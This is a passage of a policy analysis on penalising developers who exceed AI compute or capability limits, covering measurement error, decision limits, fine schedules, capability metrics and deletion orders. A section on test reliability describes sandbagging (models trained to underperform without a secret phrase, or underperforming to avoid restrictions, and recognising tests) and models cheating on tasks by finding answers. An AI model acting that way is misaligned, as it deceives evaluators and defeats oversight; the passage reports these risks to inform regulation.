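The most workable starting point is Erben and colleagues' recommendation to count everything that contributes to the final model unless the rules specifically exclude it. Their exemption for small items would need to shrink, though, because it would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of training compute. A developer who tracked exactly 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP could then have used almost 1.25 × 10^27 in total.

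### The European Commission's 30 per cent margin

An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) covers both methods of estimation. Providers may choose either, as long as they record how they made the estimate and it is accurate to within 30 per cent, according to a law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that the margin applies to the figure the provider reports. A report of 10^26 FLOP therefore means between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10^26, which is far above the EU's trigger of 10^25 across the whole range.

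A compute limit with the same margin would be very hard to enforce. If the developer in the running example reported 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the true figure could be as low as 0.91 × 10^27, which is lawful, so the report wouldn't prove a breach. The lowest possible true figure would be over the limit only if the developer reported more than 1.43 × 10^27.

The margin also allows under-reporting. A developer that had used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP could report 1.0 × 10^27 and still be within 30 per cent of the true figure, so even an excess at the top of the acceptable reporting range would be hard to distinguish from full compliance.

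With a margin of error of 6 per cent, a reported 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would mean that actual use was at least 1.22 × 10^27, which is 22 per cent over the limit of 10^27. Any reported figure above about 1.06 × 10^27 would be enough to prove some excess.

### Compute disclosures

The 6 per cent figure comes from Larsen and Dean, who argue that better records and auditing could achieve it. Under their November 2026 proposal, each AI company would log all its computing work in chip-hours, adjusted for chip quality.

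The log would record who started each job, which chips it used and when. For research jobs, it would also record the code, the data and any other jobs they started. When a model generated text for customers or staff, the log would record which model it was, the number of tokens and whether the company later used the output for training. It would also include the text, unless the company had promised a customer not to keep it.

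AI classifiers and human reviewers would separate capabilities research from everything else. Work that improves capabilities would count as capabilities research even if it also made models safer, and customer use would count if the company trained on it. In the proposal's example, a company without limits spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research, and training on customer use brings the total to 66 per cent. After the company shifts compute to other work, that total falls to 20 per cent, and the share that serves customers rises from 19 per cent to 51 per cent.

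The company would publish its figures about every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify them. Along with the figures, the company would publish its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also draw perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, at random in proportion to their compute, and describe them.

Drawing 30 projects is a fairly good check. If a tenth of the compute in this category belonged under capabilities research, the draw would include at least one misclassified project about 96 per cent of the time. If only 2 per cent did, the chance would be about 45 per cent for one disclosure and 91 per cent over four, assuming a fresh draw each time. A reader would still need a frank and detailed description of the project to recognise the mistake.

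An auditor would need access to much more than the published figures. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims that 12 AI developers had published about their models and could directly verify only 21 per cent of them from the accompanying information. The claims weren't specifically about compute, but an outsider who had only a chart of a company's chip use would have similar trouble verifying it.

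Larsen and Dean don't think the basic version of their system could withstand a company that was trying hard to game it. They argue that additional measures could limit error to about 6 per cent even if the company made a significant effort to do so. In any such system, executives could still lie, employees could mislead the executives, the company could interpret unclear categories in its own favour, and some relevant computation might take place outside its logs. Larsen and Dean published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any given detail, so 6 per cent is best treated as a target.

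The claim is also about shares of a company's compute, which isn't the same as the FLOP in one training run. Some errors cancel out in a share. If the company overstates the speed of all its chips by 10 per cent, the share that goes to research doesn't change, but the FLOP count for every run is 10 per cent too high. But measuring a share depends on classifying thousands of jobs, many of them ambiguous, whereas a limit on single runs mostly requires identifying the jobs that produced one model. The error for a single run could therefore be larger or smaller than 6 per cent.

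For a cap on shares, it also matters whether the 6 per cent error is relative or in percentage points. Suppose the cap is 15 per cent and a company's disclosure shows 20. If the error is relative, the true share is at least 18.8 per cent, which proves a breach. If the error is 6 percentage points, the true share could be as low as 14 per cent, so the disclosure doesn't prove a breach.

Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the figures in documents that carry a penalty for misreporting. They would start with the safety frameworks required by California's SB 53, where the fine for a false statement is at most $1 million, and move to financial disclosures or a dedicated law as soon as possible. They expect real liability would make chief executives and boards check the figures much more carefully. Similar records could eventually help countries check one another, since the United Nations'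 *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

### Setting a decision limit

However good the records are, a regulator has to decide how sure it must be before it fines a developer. Anti-doping authorities have the same problem with medicines that athletes may use in limited amounts. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the rules for most international sport, uses a decision limit. This is a measured value somewhat above the legal limit, and a laboratory reports a breach only if a sample exceeds it. The formula is

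decision limit = legal limit + 1.645 × u

where u is the standard uncertainty, or the typical size of a measurement error (its standard deviation). If errors follow a normal distribution, an athlete who is exactly at the legal limit has a 5 per cent chance of measuring above the decision limit.

For the asthma medicine salbutamol, the legal limit is 1,000 nanograms per millilitre of urine, and a laboratory's standard uncertainty may be at most 100. The formula gives 1,164.5, which WADA rounds up to 1,200.

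For training compute, if a 6 per cent margin represents two standard uncertainties, then u is 3 per cent of the limit, or 0.03 × 10^27 FLOP. The next table shows what happens if the regulator uses WADA's multiple of 1.645 or a different one.

| Multiple of u | Decision limit (× 10^27 FLOP) | Chance of a finding at exactly the limit | Chance at 5% over | Chance at 10% over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
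| 1 | 1.03 | 16% | 75% | 99% |
| 1.645 | 1.05 | 5% | 51% | 95% |
| 3 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 9% | 63% |

A higher multiple protects developers that comply but lets more small breaches go unpunished. A false finding could be very expensive for a developer, whereas a 5 per cent excess equals only about two weeks of growth in training compute at the fourfold yearly rate. WADA's multiple, or a slightly higher one, therefore seems about right if measurement is this accurate. A developer could also avoid most of the risk of a false finding by planning to stop a few per cent below the limit.

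The trade-off becomes much worse when measurement is less accurate. If the Commission's 30 per cent margin also represents two standard uncertainties, u is 15 per cent and WADA's formula puts the decision limit at about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. A measured 1.3 × 10^27 would then count as a breach, but it wouldn't if the regulator had to show that every value within the margin was above the legal limit. The law would have to state which standard applies.

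If a developer used 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, its measured compute would exceed that decision limit only about 64 per cent of the time. If the regulator examined half of such runs, this allowance for error would lower the chance of a penalty from 50 to 32 per cent and raise the fine needed to remove the $2 billion gain from $4 billion to about $6.3 billion. A developer that deliberately used 10 per cent more compute than allowed would have only a 16 per cent chance of being found in breach, even if the regulator examined every run.

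Legislators could respond by lowering the legal limit. If they thought runs above 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP were too dangerous and the measurement uncertainty u was 15 per cent, they could set the legal limit at 0.8 × 10^27, which would put the decision limit at roughly 1.0 × 10^27. But law-abiding developers would lose a fifth of their allowance because of poor measurement, and a run of exactly 1.0 × 10^27 would still go unpunished about half the time.

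The comparison with doping has an important limit. An accredited laboratory tests the athlete's sample, while a developer would usually produce its own compute estimate. A decision limit protects against random error but not against a developer that consistently chooses the more favourable method. If it could pick between estimates of 1.3 and 0.93 × 10^27 FLOP, it would naturally report the lower one. The regulator should therefore fix the method before training begins and have an auditor do the calculation. (A decision limit could work for capability tests too, but their errors are harder to estimate.)

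Erben and colleagues also suggest checking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. A better training method would produce the same pattern as an inaccurate report, so that pattern could justify an inspection but not a fine.

### How error affects the size of the fine

Once the measured total is above the decision limit, the regulator subtracts the legal limit to find the excess. This makes the relative error larger. A 6 per cent error in a total of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP is 0.078 × 10^27, which is 26 per cent of the excess. More generally, if e is the relative error in the total and x is the excess as a fraction of the limit, the relative error in the excess is

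e × (1 + x) / x

For a 10 per cent excess and a 6 per cent error in the total, this is 66 per cent.

Rising rates magnify the error further. The table compares fines, in millions of dollars, under the constant rate of $50 million a point and the banded schedule, whose rates rise from $10 million to $100 million a point. It assumes a 6 per cent margin.

| Measured excess | True excess could be | Constant rate | Range | Rising bands | Range |
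|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–11% | 250 | 0–565 | 50 | 0–239 |
| 10% | 3–17% | 500 | 170–830 | 200 | 34–398 |
| 20% | 13–27% | 1,000 | 640–1,360 | 500 | 284–1,220 |
| 30% | 22–38% | 1,500 | 1,110–1,890 | 1,500 | 720–2,280 |

At a measured excess of 30 per cent, the fine is $1.5 billion under both schedules, but it could be wrong by 26 per cent under the constant rate and by 52 per cent under the rising bands.

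Measurement errors also raise the average fine under rising bands. Suppose a developer is actually 20 per cent over the limit, and the measurement is equally likely to be about 13 or 27 per cent. Under the constant rate, the two fines average $1 billion, the same as the fine for 20 per cent. Under the rising bands they average $752 million, about 50 per cent more than the correct $500 million. Steep bands therefore make sense only if measurement is accurate or each band is much wider than the likely error.

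A cautious regulator might charge only for the excess it can prove. The EU does something similar for carmakers when it resolves doubtful registrations in their favour. In the running example, with a 6 per cent margin of error, the regulator can prove an excess of 22 points, and the constant rate gives a fine of $1.11 billion instead of $1.5 billion.

Fining a developer only for the excess the regulator can prove rewards bad records. If poor records raised the margin of error to 20 per cent, the regulator could prove an excess of only 4 points, and the fine would fall by $910 million to $200 million. It is better to use the decision limit only to decide whether there was a breach, and then base the fine on the best estimate of the excess. The decision limit should depend on the largest uncertainty the rules permit, as WADA's does, so that a developer can't raise it by keeping worse records.

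### Penalties for poor records and late reports

A regulator can prove that a log is missing much more easily than it can prove that a developer exceeded the compute limit. A separate penalty for poor records is therefore useful, and it should be at least as large as the amount a developer could save by keeping poor records. Erben and colleagues list the basic information a regulator would need to check an estimate: how long training took, the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, and the main features of the model's design.

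One effective penalty for missing records is to assume the worst about what they would have shown, as California's groundwater agencies can do with unmetered wells. Suppose a developer's logs cover nine-tenths of the chip-hours for a training run and record 0.95 × 10^27 FLOP. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed during the missing tenth, the total is about 1.06 × 10^27. If the regulator assumes they ran at full speed, the total is 1.21 × 10^27. Under the constant rate, that assumption raises the fine from about $280 million to $1.07 billion, which gives the developer a strong reason to keep complete logs.

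This would be harsh on a developer whose logging system had failed. The developer should be able to rebut the assumption with other evidence, such as electricity use or a cloud provider's bills. If it couldn't, the regulator could still reduce the fine for an honest failure, but only by a limited amount.

Late reports need different treatment because they can prevent the regulator from stopping a breach in progress. Suppose the run in the example lasts 120 days at a steady pace, so it crosses the limit on day 93. If the developer reports every two weeks, the regulator learns of the breach on day 98, when the run is about 6 per cent over the limit. If the developer reports every 90 days, the first report shows a lawful run and the next isn't due until two months after training has ended.

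A developer that delays the report due on day 98 until the run is complete gains 22 days. Under the gain formula used for the penalty schedules, those days are worth about $1.5 billion, or roughly $70 million a day, if the regulator would otherwise have stopped the run. By comparison, New York's fine for not filing a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day.

A daily fine high enough to deter this delay would be far too high for an ordinary late form. The regulator could instead charge small fixed fines for most late reports and require a developer to pause any run close to the limit until the report arrives. Developers could plan for this rule. Erben and colleagues think developers typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins how much compute a model will need, so a developer could report its planned total before the run started and update it as the run went on.

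## Can a fine be scaled to excess capability?

Training compute matters to regulators mainly because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. A fine for excess capability would target capability directly, and it would still work if a new method allowed dangerous models to be trained with little compute. On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proposal that would require developers to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing certain thresholds. The main sanction in Anthropic's proposal is a power to block a model, while OpenAI's proposal has no sanction.

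### What the two companies proposed

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside each company, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors without human involvement), and pacing of the frontier more generally. He still thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on a conservative blog, summarises the first two elements. Developers would assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block training, internal use or release if it found the risk unacceptable. Tech Trenches adds that an agency would set thresholds and could block models that crossed them without matching safeguards.

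Anthropic has been moving from compute thresholds towards capability thresholds for some months. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the framework the company published in June. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would later replace the compute figure with a capability threshold, because dangerous models will probably need less and less compute. The blogger Zvi complains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Anthropic says it prefers capability tests but has not named a concrete measure.

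Amodei is more specific about the speed limit in a passage quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Even this rule requires someone to judge which new models are significantly more capable.

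In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also say developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test for the first threshold would mainly be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity as the measure, alongside other evaluations, but they don't specify a number, an enforcer or a penalty. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

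### Too weak or too strong?

Häggström, who wants Anthropic to stop, estimates how much delay its voluntary 14-day wait would add. If six more generations of models remain before one that nobody can control, the total is 84 days. On the same assumption, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, a much more serious delay. Häggström thinks that six generations may be a large overestimate.

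Other critics doubt that the rules would work. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who says the industry could still get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. It also cites Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argue that regulators can't approve models one at a time because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. Official approval might then only make dangerous work look safe. Zvi, responding to Amodei, worries that a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without being candid, and says Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for SB 53 and another for its own purposes.

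The opposite complaint is that the plan gives officials and large companies too much power. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, who says that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the regulators who could shut it down, and that regulating companies with many lawyers lets those companies write the rules. Tech Trenches adds that a large, newly listed company can afford testing, evaluators and a long wait more easily than a company still trying to reach the frontier.

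A draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in October would have given officials much less power. According to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a federal judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

The worry about unchecked officials is a good reason to have an appeals process. Westover and Sheffield's objection is harder to answer. It applies to fines as well as approvals, because a fine for excess capability can only be as accurate as the measurement of that capability.

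### Does capability have a unit?

Perplexity is the best candidate so far. Jakub Pachocki makes the case for it in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which also explains that OpenAI's scores are below 1 because they are logarithms of perplexity, measured on OpenAI's internal code. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 means that it was about as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and GPT-4's 0.91 corresponds to about 2.5 options.

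A METR employee whom Zvi quotes, writing in a personal capacity, thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Companies can compare scores if they split text into tokens in the same way. Microsoft and OpenAI do, so Microsoft could measure its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, and its score of 0.819 was close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Otherwise, two models that predict a 1,000-byte text equally well could score 0.8 and 1.0 because one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Measuring the error per byte would fix this, but the companies would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

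The bigger difficulty is deciding how large the fine for each hundredth of a point should be. Pachocki says OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. No model can predict a text perfectly, so scores have a floor, and he expects small gains to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach it. Nobody knows where the floor is, but if it were 0.60, an improvement from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error, while one from 0.70 to 0.66 would remove two-fifths. A constant fine per hundredth would be the same for both.

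Perplexity also misses whatever developers add after pre-training. Zvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and reasoning. A fine based on perplexity would have charged OpenAI almost nothing for that progress.

Tests of what a model can do avoid that problem, but their results can depend heavily on scoring rules. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes half the time. The result can depend on how evaluators score attempts in which the model cheats, for example by finding the answers instead of doing the task. In a hypothetical case, a model's time horizon might be 12 hours if evaluators count those attempts as failures, 48 hours if they exclude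 them and 192 hours if they count them as successes. If the law set a limit of 24 hours and a fine of $1 billion for each doubling above it, the developer would owe nothing, $1 billion or $3 billion, depending on the scoring rule.

A model's score also depends on the software around it, which can, for example, keep notes so that the model doesn't lose track of a long task. Suppose a model scores 65 per cent on a test with the evaluator's standard software and 95 per cent with software its developer designed for it. If the limit were 80 per cent, the model would be within the limit with the standard software and 15 points over it with the developer's. Even a far more capable model could exceed the limit by only 5 points more, because the score can't go above 100 per cent.

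Counting the higher result seems reasonable, since anyone who wanted to do harm would use the better software. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that a system's capabilities increasingly come from its supporting software and the computing power used to run it, as well as from the model. But a model could then exceed the limit a year after training because somebody else wrote a better tool for it. A developer shouldn't owe a fine for that, though a regulator might still want to restrict the model.

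#### Composite indices

A composite index combines many tests, so an error in one test matters less. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Capabilities Index, which puts models on a common scale by estimating how hard each test is and how able each model is. The scale's zero point and unit size are conventions, as they are for temperature in Celsius. Scores can also shift when new results change the estimates, so a law would have to specify one edition of the index.

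A regulator could give a point some meaning by converting it into time. If the best models normally gain 12 points a year, a model 3 points over a limit is three months ahead of it, and the regulator could base the fine on what a three-month lead is worth. But the conversion changes with the pace of progress. Tech Trenches reports METR's estimate that models at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At those rates, 3 points would be a lead of between one month and a little over two.

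An average is also a poor measure of particular dangers. A model could be ordinary at most things and exceptionally good at designing pathogens, and a developer could lower the model's index score by neglecting harmless skills. A composite index could help a regulator choose which models to examine, but when setting fines, a fixed amount for each of a few broad levels would be easier to defend than a charge per point.

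### Why tests can miss ability

A test can also miss some of what a model can do. Evaluators call the work of bringing out a model's full abilities elicitation. It includes writing better instructions, supplying tools, allowing more time and training the model further on similar tasks. Lovely's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* quotes METR's researchers on an early comparison of AI agents with human engineers. They said they had made only a limited effort to set up the agents well and strongly expected better elicitation to improve the results greatly.

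A fine would give developers a reason to elicit less of a model's capability in testing. An evaluator who gives a model one attempt instead of ten can still report the result truthfully, and the developer can say it followed the usual procedure.

Models can also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. A model might also underperform without anyone intending it, if it had learned that high scores on dangerous tasks lead to more restrictions. Sandbagging is harder to detect when a model can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Pachocki expects such test awareness to increase as models improve.

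These errors mostly make a model look less capable than it is. The decision limit used for compute doesn't help, because it protects developers against random errors that make a measurement too high. The regulator would need its own evaluators, with permission to fine-tune the model and use the best available tools. They could also compare different kinds of evidence. Excellent perplexity with poor test results, for example, would be suspicious but wouldn't prove cheating.

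### Learning too late

A developer can count its compute during training and stop at the limit, but it can't do the same with most abilities. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that developers often learn what a new model can do only after they have built it. Perplexity is a partial exception, because a developer can check it throughout pre-training and forecast it fairly well from scaling laws. However, it leaves out much of what makes a model capable.

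A strict fine for excess capability would therefore punish developers for forecasting errors. Suppose the limit is 160 on some index and a developer's forecasts have a typical error (one standard deviation) of 3 points. If it aims for 157, it has a 16 per cent chance of exceeding the limit by accident. If exceeding the limit always brings a $1.5 billion fine, the expected cost is about $240 million. To reduce the chance to 5 per cent, the developer would have to aim for about 155. Some caution is useful, but careful developers would build less capable models than the limit allows, and some would still be fined through bad luck.

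A strict fine would also discourage testing, which is a worse problem. Suppose a developer has finished a model and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is over the limit. If it tests thoroughly and must report the result, its expected fine is 30 per cent of $1.5 billion, or $450 million. If it doesn't test, and the regulator would discover only half of the models over the limit, its expected fine is half that, or $225 million. The developer therefore has a reason not to test, and if it doesn't, the regulator learns less about the most dangerous models.

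Compute could still help to identify which models to test, as *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an older article in Transformer, argues.

### Fining what the developer does

The law could instead fine developers for how they behave when a model might be over a capability limit. The regulator would still need tests, but the fine wouldn't depend on the exact score.

| Conduct | What the regulator has to prove | What the fine could grow with |
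|---|---|---|
| Skipping a required test | The developer has filed no valid report | The size of the model |
| Training on after a warning score | When the warning came | Compute used afterwards |
| Releasing a model without approval | The date of release | Days on sale or revenue |
| Using a model in research during the waiting period | Logs showing the use | Days of use |

The first fine corrects the incentive not to test. In the example above, a fine of more than $225 million for skipping the test would make testing the cheaper choice, as long as the regulator always noticed a missing report, which should be easy. The regulator would also have to set a minimum standard for eliciting the model's capabilities, because otherwise a developer could run a superficial test.

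A warning score lets a regulator base the fine on compute instead of capability. Suppose developers must pause for review whenever a model reaches a certain score during training. If a developer gets that score at 0.9 × 10^27 FLOP but continues to 1.0 × 10^27, the regulator can fine it for the extra 10^26 FLOP. At five times the market cost, the rate used in the constant schedule earlier, the fine would be $500 million. Nobody has to decide how much more capable the model became in between. Because the developer had a clear chance to comply, it could not easily blame bad luck, and any adjustment for intent would be much simpler.

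Fines for conduct, such as skipping a test or ignoring its result, also suit thresholds that are still rough. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI*, describes companies' early "if-then" commitments to adopt particular safeguards if their models reach some ability. Many were vague and openly preliminary, and he thought it better to try them out and revise them often than to wait for polished ones. A company facing a billion-dollar fine for passing its own threshold would write the vaguest threshold it could. It would have less to fear from writing a specific one if the fine were for conduct instead.

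The main weakness of this approach is that a developer could follow every procedure, still build something dangerous, and owe no fine. The power to block a model would matter most in such cases. Developers would also remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, if legislators followed Amodei's suggestion, quoted by Zvi, that complying with AI legislation shouldn't shield companies from ordinary liability.

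### A daily fine for breaking the waiting period

The waiting period is the easiest of these rules to pair with a growing fine, because the excess is counted in days. The figures here are this reference's own, not anyone's proposal. The example again values a month's lead at $1 billion, or about $33 million a day. If the new model makes research 30 per cent faster than the old one, each day of early use puts the developer 0.3 days further ahead, which is worth $10 million. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the fine must exceed $20 million a day. A developer that starts on day 41 of a 60-day wait has 20 days of unlawful use, gains $200 million and should owe more than $400 million.

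The rate depends mostly on how much the model speeds up research. If it doubled the speed, each day would be worth $33 million and the daily fine would have to exceed $67 million. METR estimates a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, but the company's use of AI probably accounts for about 80 per cent of that, and a single new model would normally add less. If the law capped fines at $1.5 billion, a fine of $20 million a day would reach the cap after 75 days, which is longer than a 60-day wait, but a fine of $67 million a day would reach it after about 22.

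Under a flat daily rate, a developer could use the model intensively for a single weekend, perhaps to write a large set of training data, and pay for only two days. Adding a fixed amount for any deliberate use, say $200 million, would close this loophole. An engineer who accidentally opened the wrong model shouldn't trigger the fixed amount.

Enforcement would depend on records of who used the model and for what. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei doesn't say anyone will check Anthropic's own 14 days or log which jobs use the new model. He does say an evaluator could judge which work qualifies for the safety exemption. To make that possible, a law could require developers to restrict access to a new model during the wait and record every job that uses it. The regulator could treat days with missing records as days of use.

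### Orders to stop, withhold or delete

If a model is dangerous, a fine alone does not make it safer. The developer pays once but can use the model for years. Customers keep paying for it, researchers keep using it to build its successor, and thieves can still steal it.

An order to withhold the model also reduces the fine needed for deterrence. If the gain from a breach is g, the detection probability is p, and the order removes an amount r of the gain, the fine must exceed

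g / p − r

Suppose the developer in the running example exceeds a capability limit, and its $2 billion gain would arrive evenly over two years. If the regulator orders the model withdrawn after three months, the developer loses $1.75 billion of that gain. At 50 per cent detection, the necessary fine falls from $4 billion to $2.25 billion. At 90 per cent, it falls from about $2.2 billion to $470 million, which is well below the EU's ceiling. A withdrawal order has no effect on undetected breaches, so it works best where detection is already good. It would also remove much less of the gain if most of it came in the first few weeks, for instance from research the model did for its owner.

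A stop order does the least harm during training, because the developer hasn't yet paid for the rest of the run and nobody depends on the model. Withdrawing a model that customers already use is more disruptive, so a regulator might have to give them time to switch.

The EU already has some of these powers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the request faces a fine under Article 101. But Article 93 concerns access to the market and doesn't mention deletion. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a developer uses only for research or development before putting them on the market. The Commission might therefore have no power over a developer that kept a very capable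 model to itself and used it to build the next one, which is the use that a waiting period is supposed to delay.

American regulators have gone further, though for a different kind of breach. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had to delete the photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed with them. In 2022 the FTC and the Justice Department reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms derived from the data.

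These cases show that a regulator can make a company delete a model as well as its training data. But they were settlements with companies whose main business wasn't the deleted model, and the FTC could point to data that the companies should never have used. A frontier developer would fight much harder over a model that cost more than a billion dollars to train. A legislature that wants deletion to be a remedy for exceeding a capability limit should therefore say so in the statute.

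Deletion is also irreversible, which is a problem because capability is hard to measure. If a court later found that the model had been within the limit, the developer would have to train it again. The regulator could first order the developer to hand every copy to an independent custodian and cut off all access, and require deletion only after any appeal. The stored copies would also preserve the evidence for the appeal, but they would need strong protection against theft.

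Even after deleting an entire model, the developer may have backups, or earlier checkpoints that it could quickly train to the same level. If it has published the model's parameters, no order can recover the copies other people have. Smaller models may have been trained on the model's outputs, and the FTC's practice of including derived algorithms in deletion orders is a useful precedent for those. But nobody can sensibly delete every piece of code the model wrote or every experiment it suggested. The engineers also keep what they learned, so they could probably rebuild the model for less than it first cost. A deletion order should therefore also bar the developer from training a replacement until it has met the conditions it originally skipped.

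## Who could enforce a penalty between companies or between states?

Fines, stop orders and deletion orders all need a regulator with authority over the developer. If companies agreed on a limit among themselves, they would have to hold each other to it. States that agreed on a limit would have to do the same, because no regulator has authority over them.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing the leading American companies have to a joint agreement. President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the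 process. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS notes. It also sets no limit on compute or capability, so a company couldn't break it just by training a very large model.

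In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, criticises the pact's wording. CFIUS's own agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The pact states only what the signatories "believe" each company "should" do, and nobody could prove that a company had broken such a promise.

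The accord might still have some legal force. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the argument that because the commitments are public, the FTC could punish a company that breaks them. The accord's text also ends more firmly, with the companies "committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

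The FTC would have to show that the promise was deceptive. Under its usual test, described in Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy*, a statement must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and must matter to that consumer's decision. A promise of "robust" controls is hard to prove false because "robust" is a matter of opinion. A public promise to keep every training run below 10^27 FLOP would be much easier to prove false, but it might not matter to a customer who chose a chatbot because it writes good code.

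Even if the FTC won, it generally couldn't fine a company for a first deceptive promise. It would normally obtain an order and could then seek fines if the company disobeyed it. In 2025 the maximum was a little over $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counted separately. A single violation lasting sixty days could therefore cost a company up to about $3.2 million. The total can be far larger when the FTC counts many violations. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken an earlier privacy order.

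The current FTC may also be reluctant to bring such a case. According to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the agency still pursues false claims about AI products, but the government has told it to avoid theories of liability that unduly burden innovation. The Cato Institute worries instead that, because the accord doesn't define any sanctions, officials could choose almost any, including export controls that would amount to a ban on selling a model. A company can avoid the risk of both an FTC case and such sanctions by promising less.

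### A contract with its own penalties

Companies could instead sign a contract that sets a limit, names an auditor and specifies how much a company would owe the others for exceeding the limit by a given amount. Because these payments, called liquidated damages, are agreed in advance, the other companies wouldn't have to prove what the breach had cost them.

Each company could also pay a deposit to a bank or another third party, much as a regulator might require, to be released if the auditor certified a breach. The offender would then have to sue to get its money back, whereas without the deposit the others would have to sue to collect. If the money went to rivals, they would have a reason to make weak accusations. Sending it to safety research would avoid that, but the payment would be harder to present as compensation.

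Courts refuse to enforce some penalty clauses. The leading English case is Cavendish v Makdessi, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015. Makdessi had sold a large stake in an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. When he broke the promise, the contract deprived him of the remaining instalments of the price and let the buyer purchase his other shares cheaply. The court enforced both terms. It held that a clause is an unenforceable penalty only if the burden it imposes is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the contract performed.

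The court decided a second case in the same judgment that is closer to a compute limit. A motorist had overstayed a two-hour parking limit by almost an hour, and the operator charged him 85 pounds. The operator had lost nothing, but the court upheld the charge because keeping spaces free for other drivers was a legitimate interest. AI companies could similarly argue that they have a legitimate interest in preventing a race, and that this justifies a payment larger than their losses.

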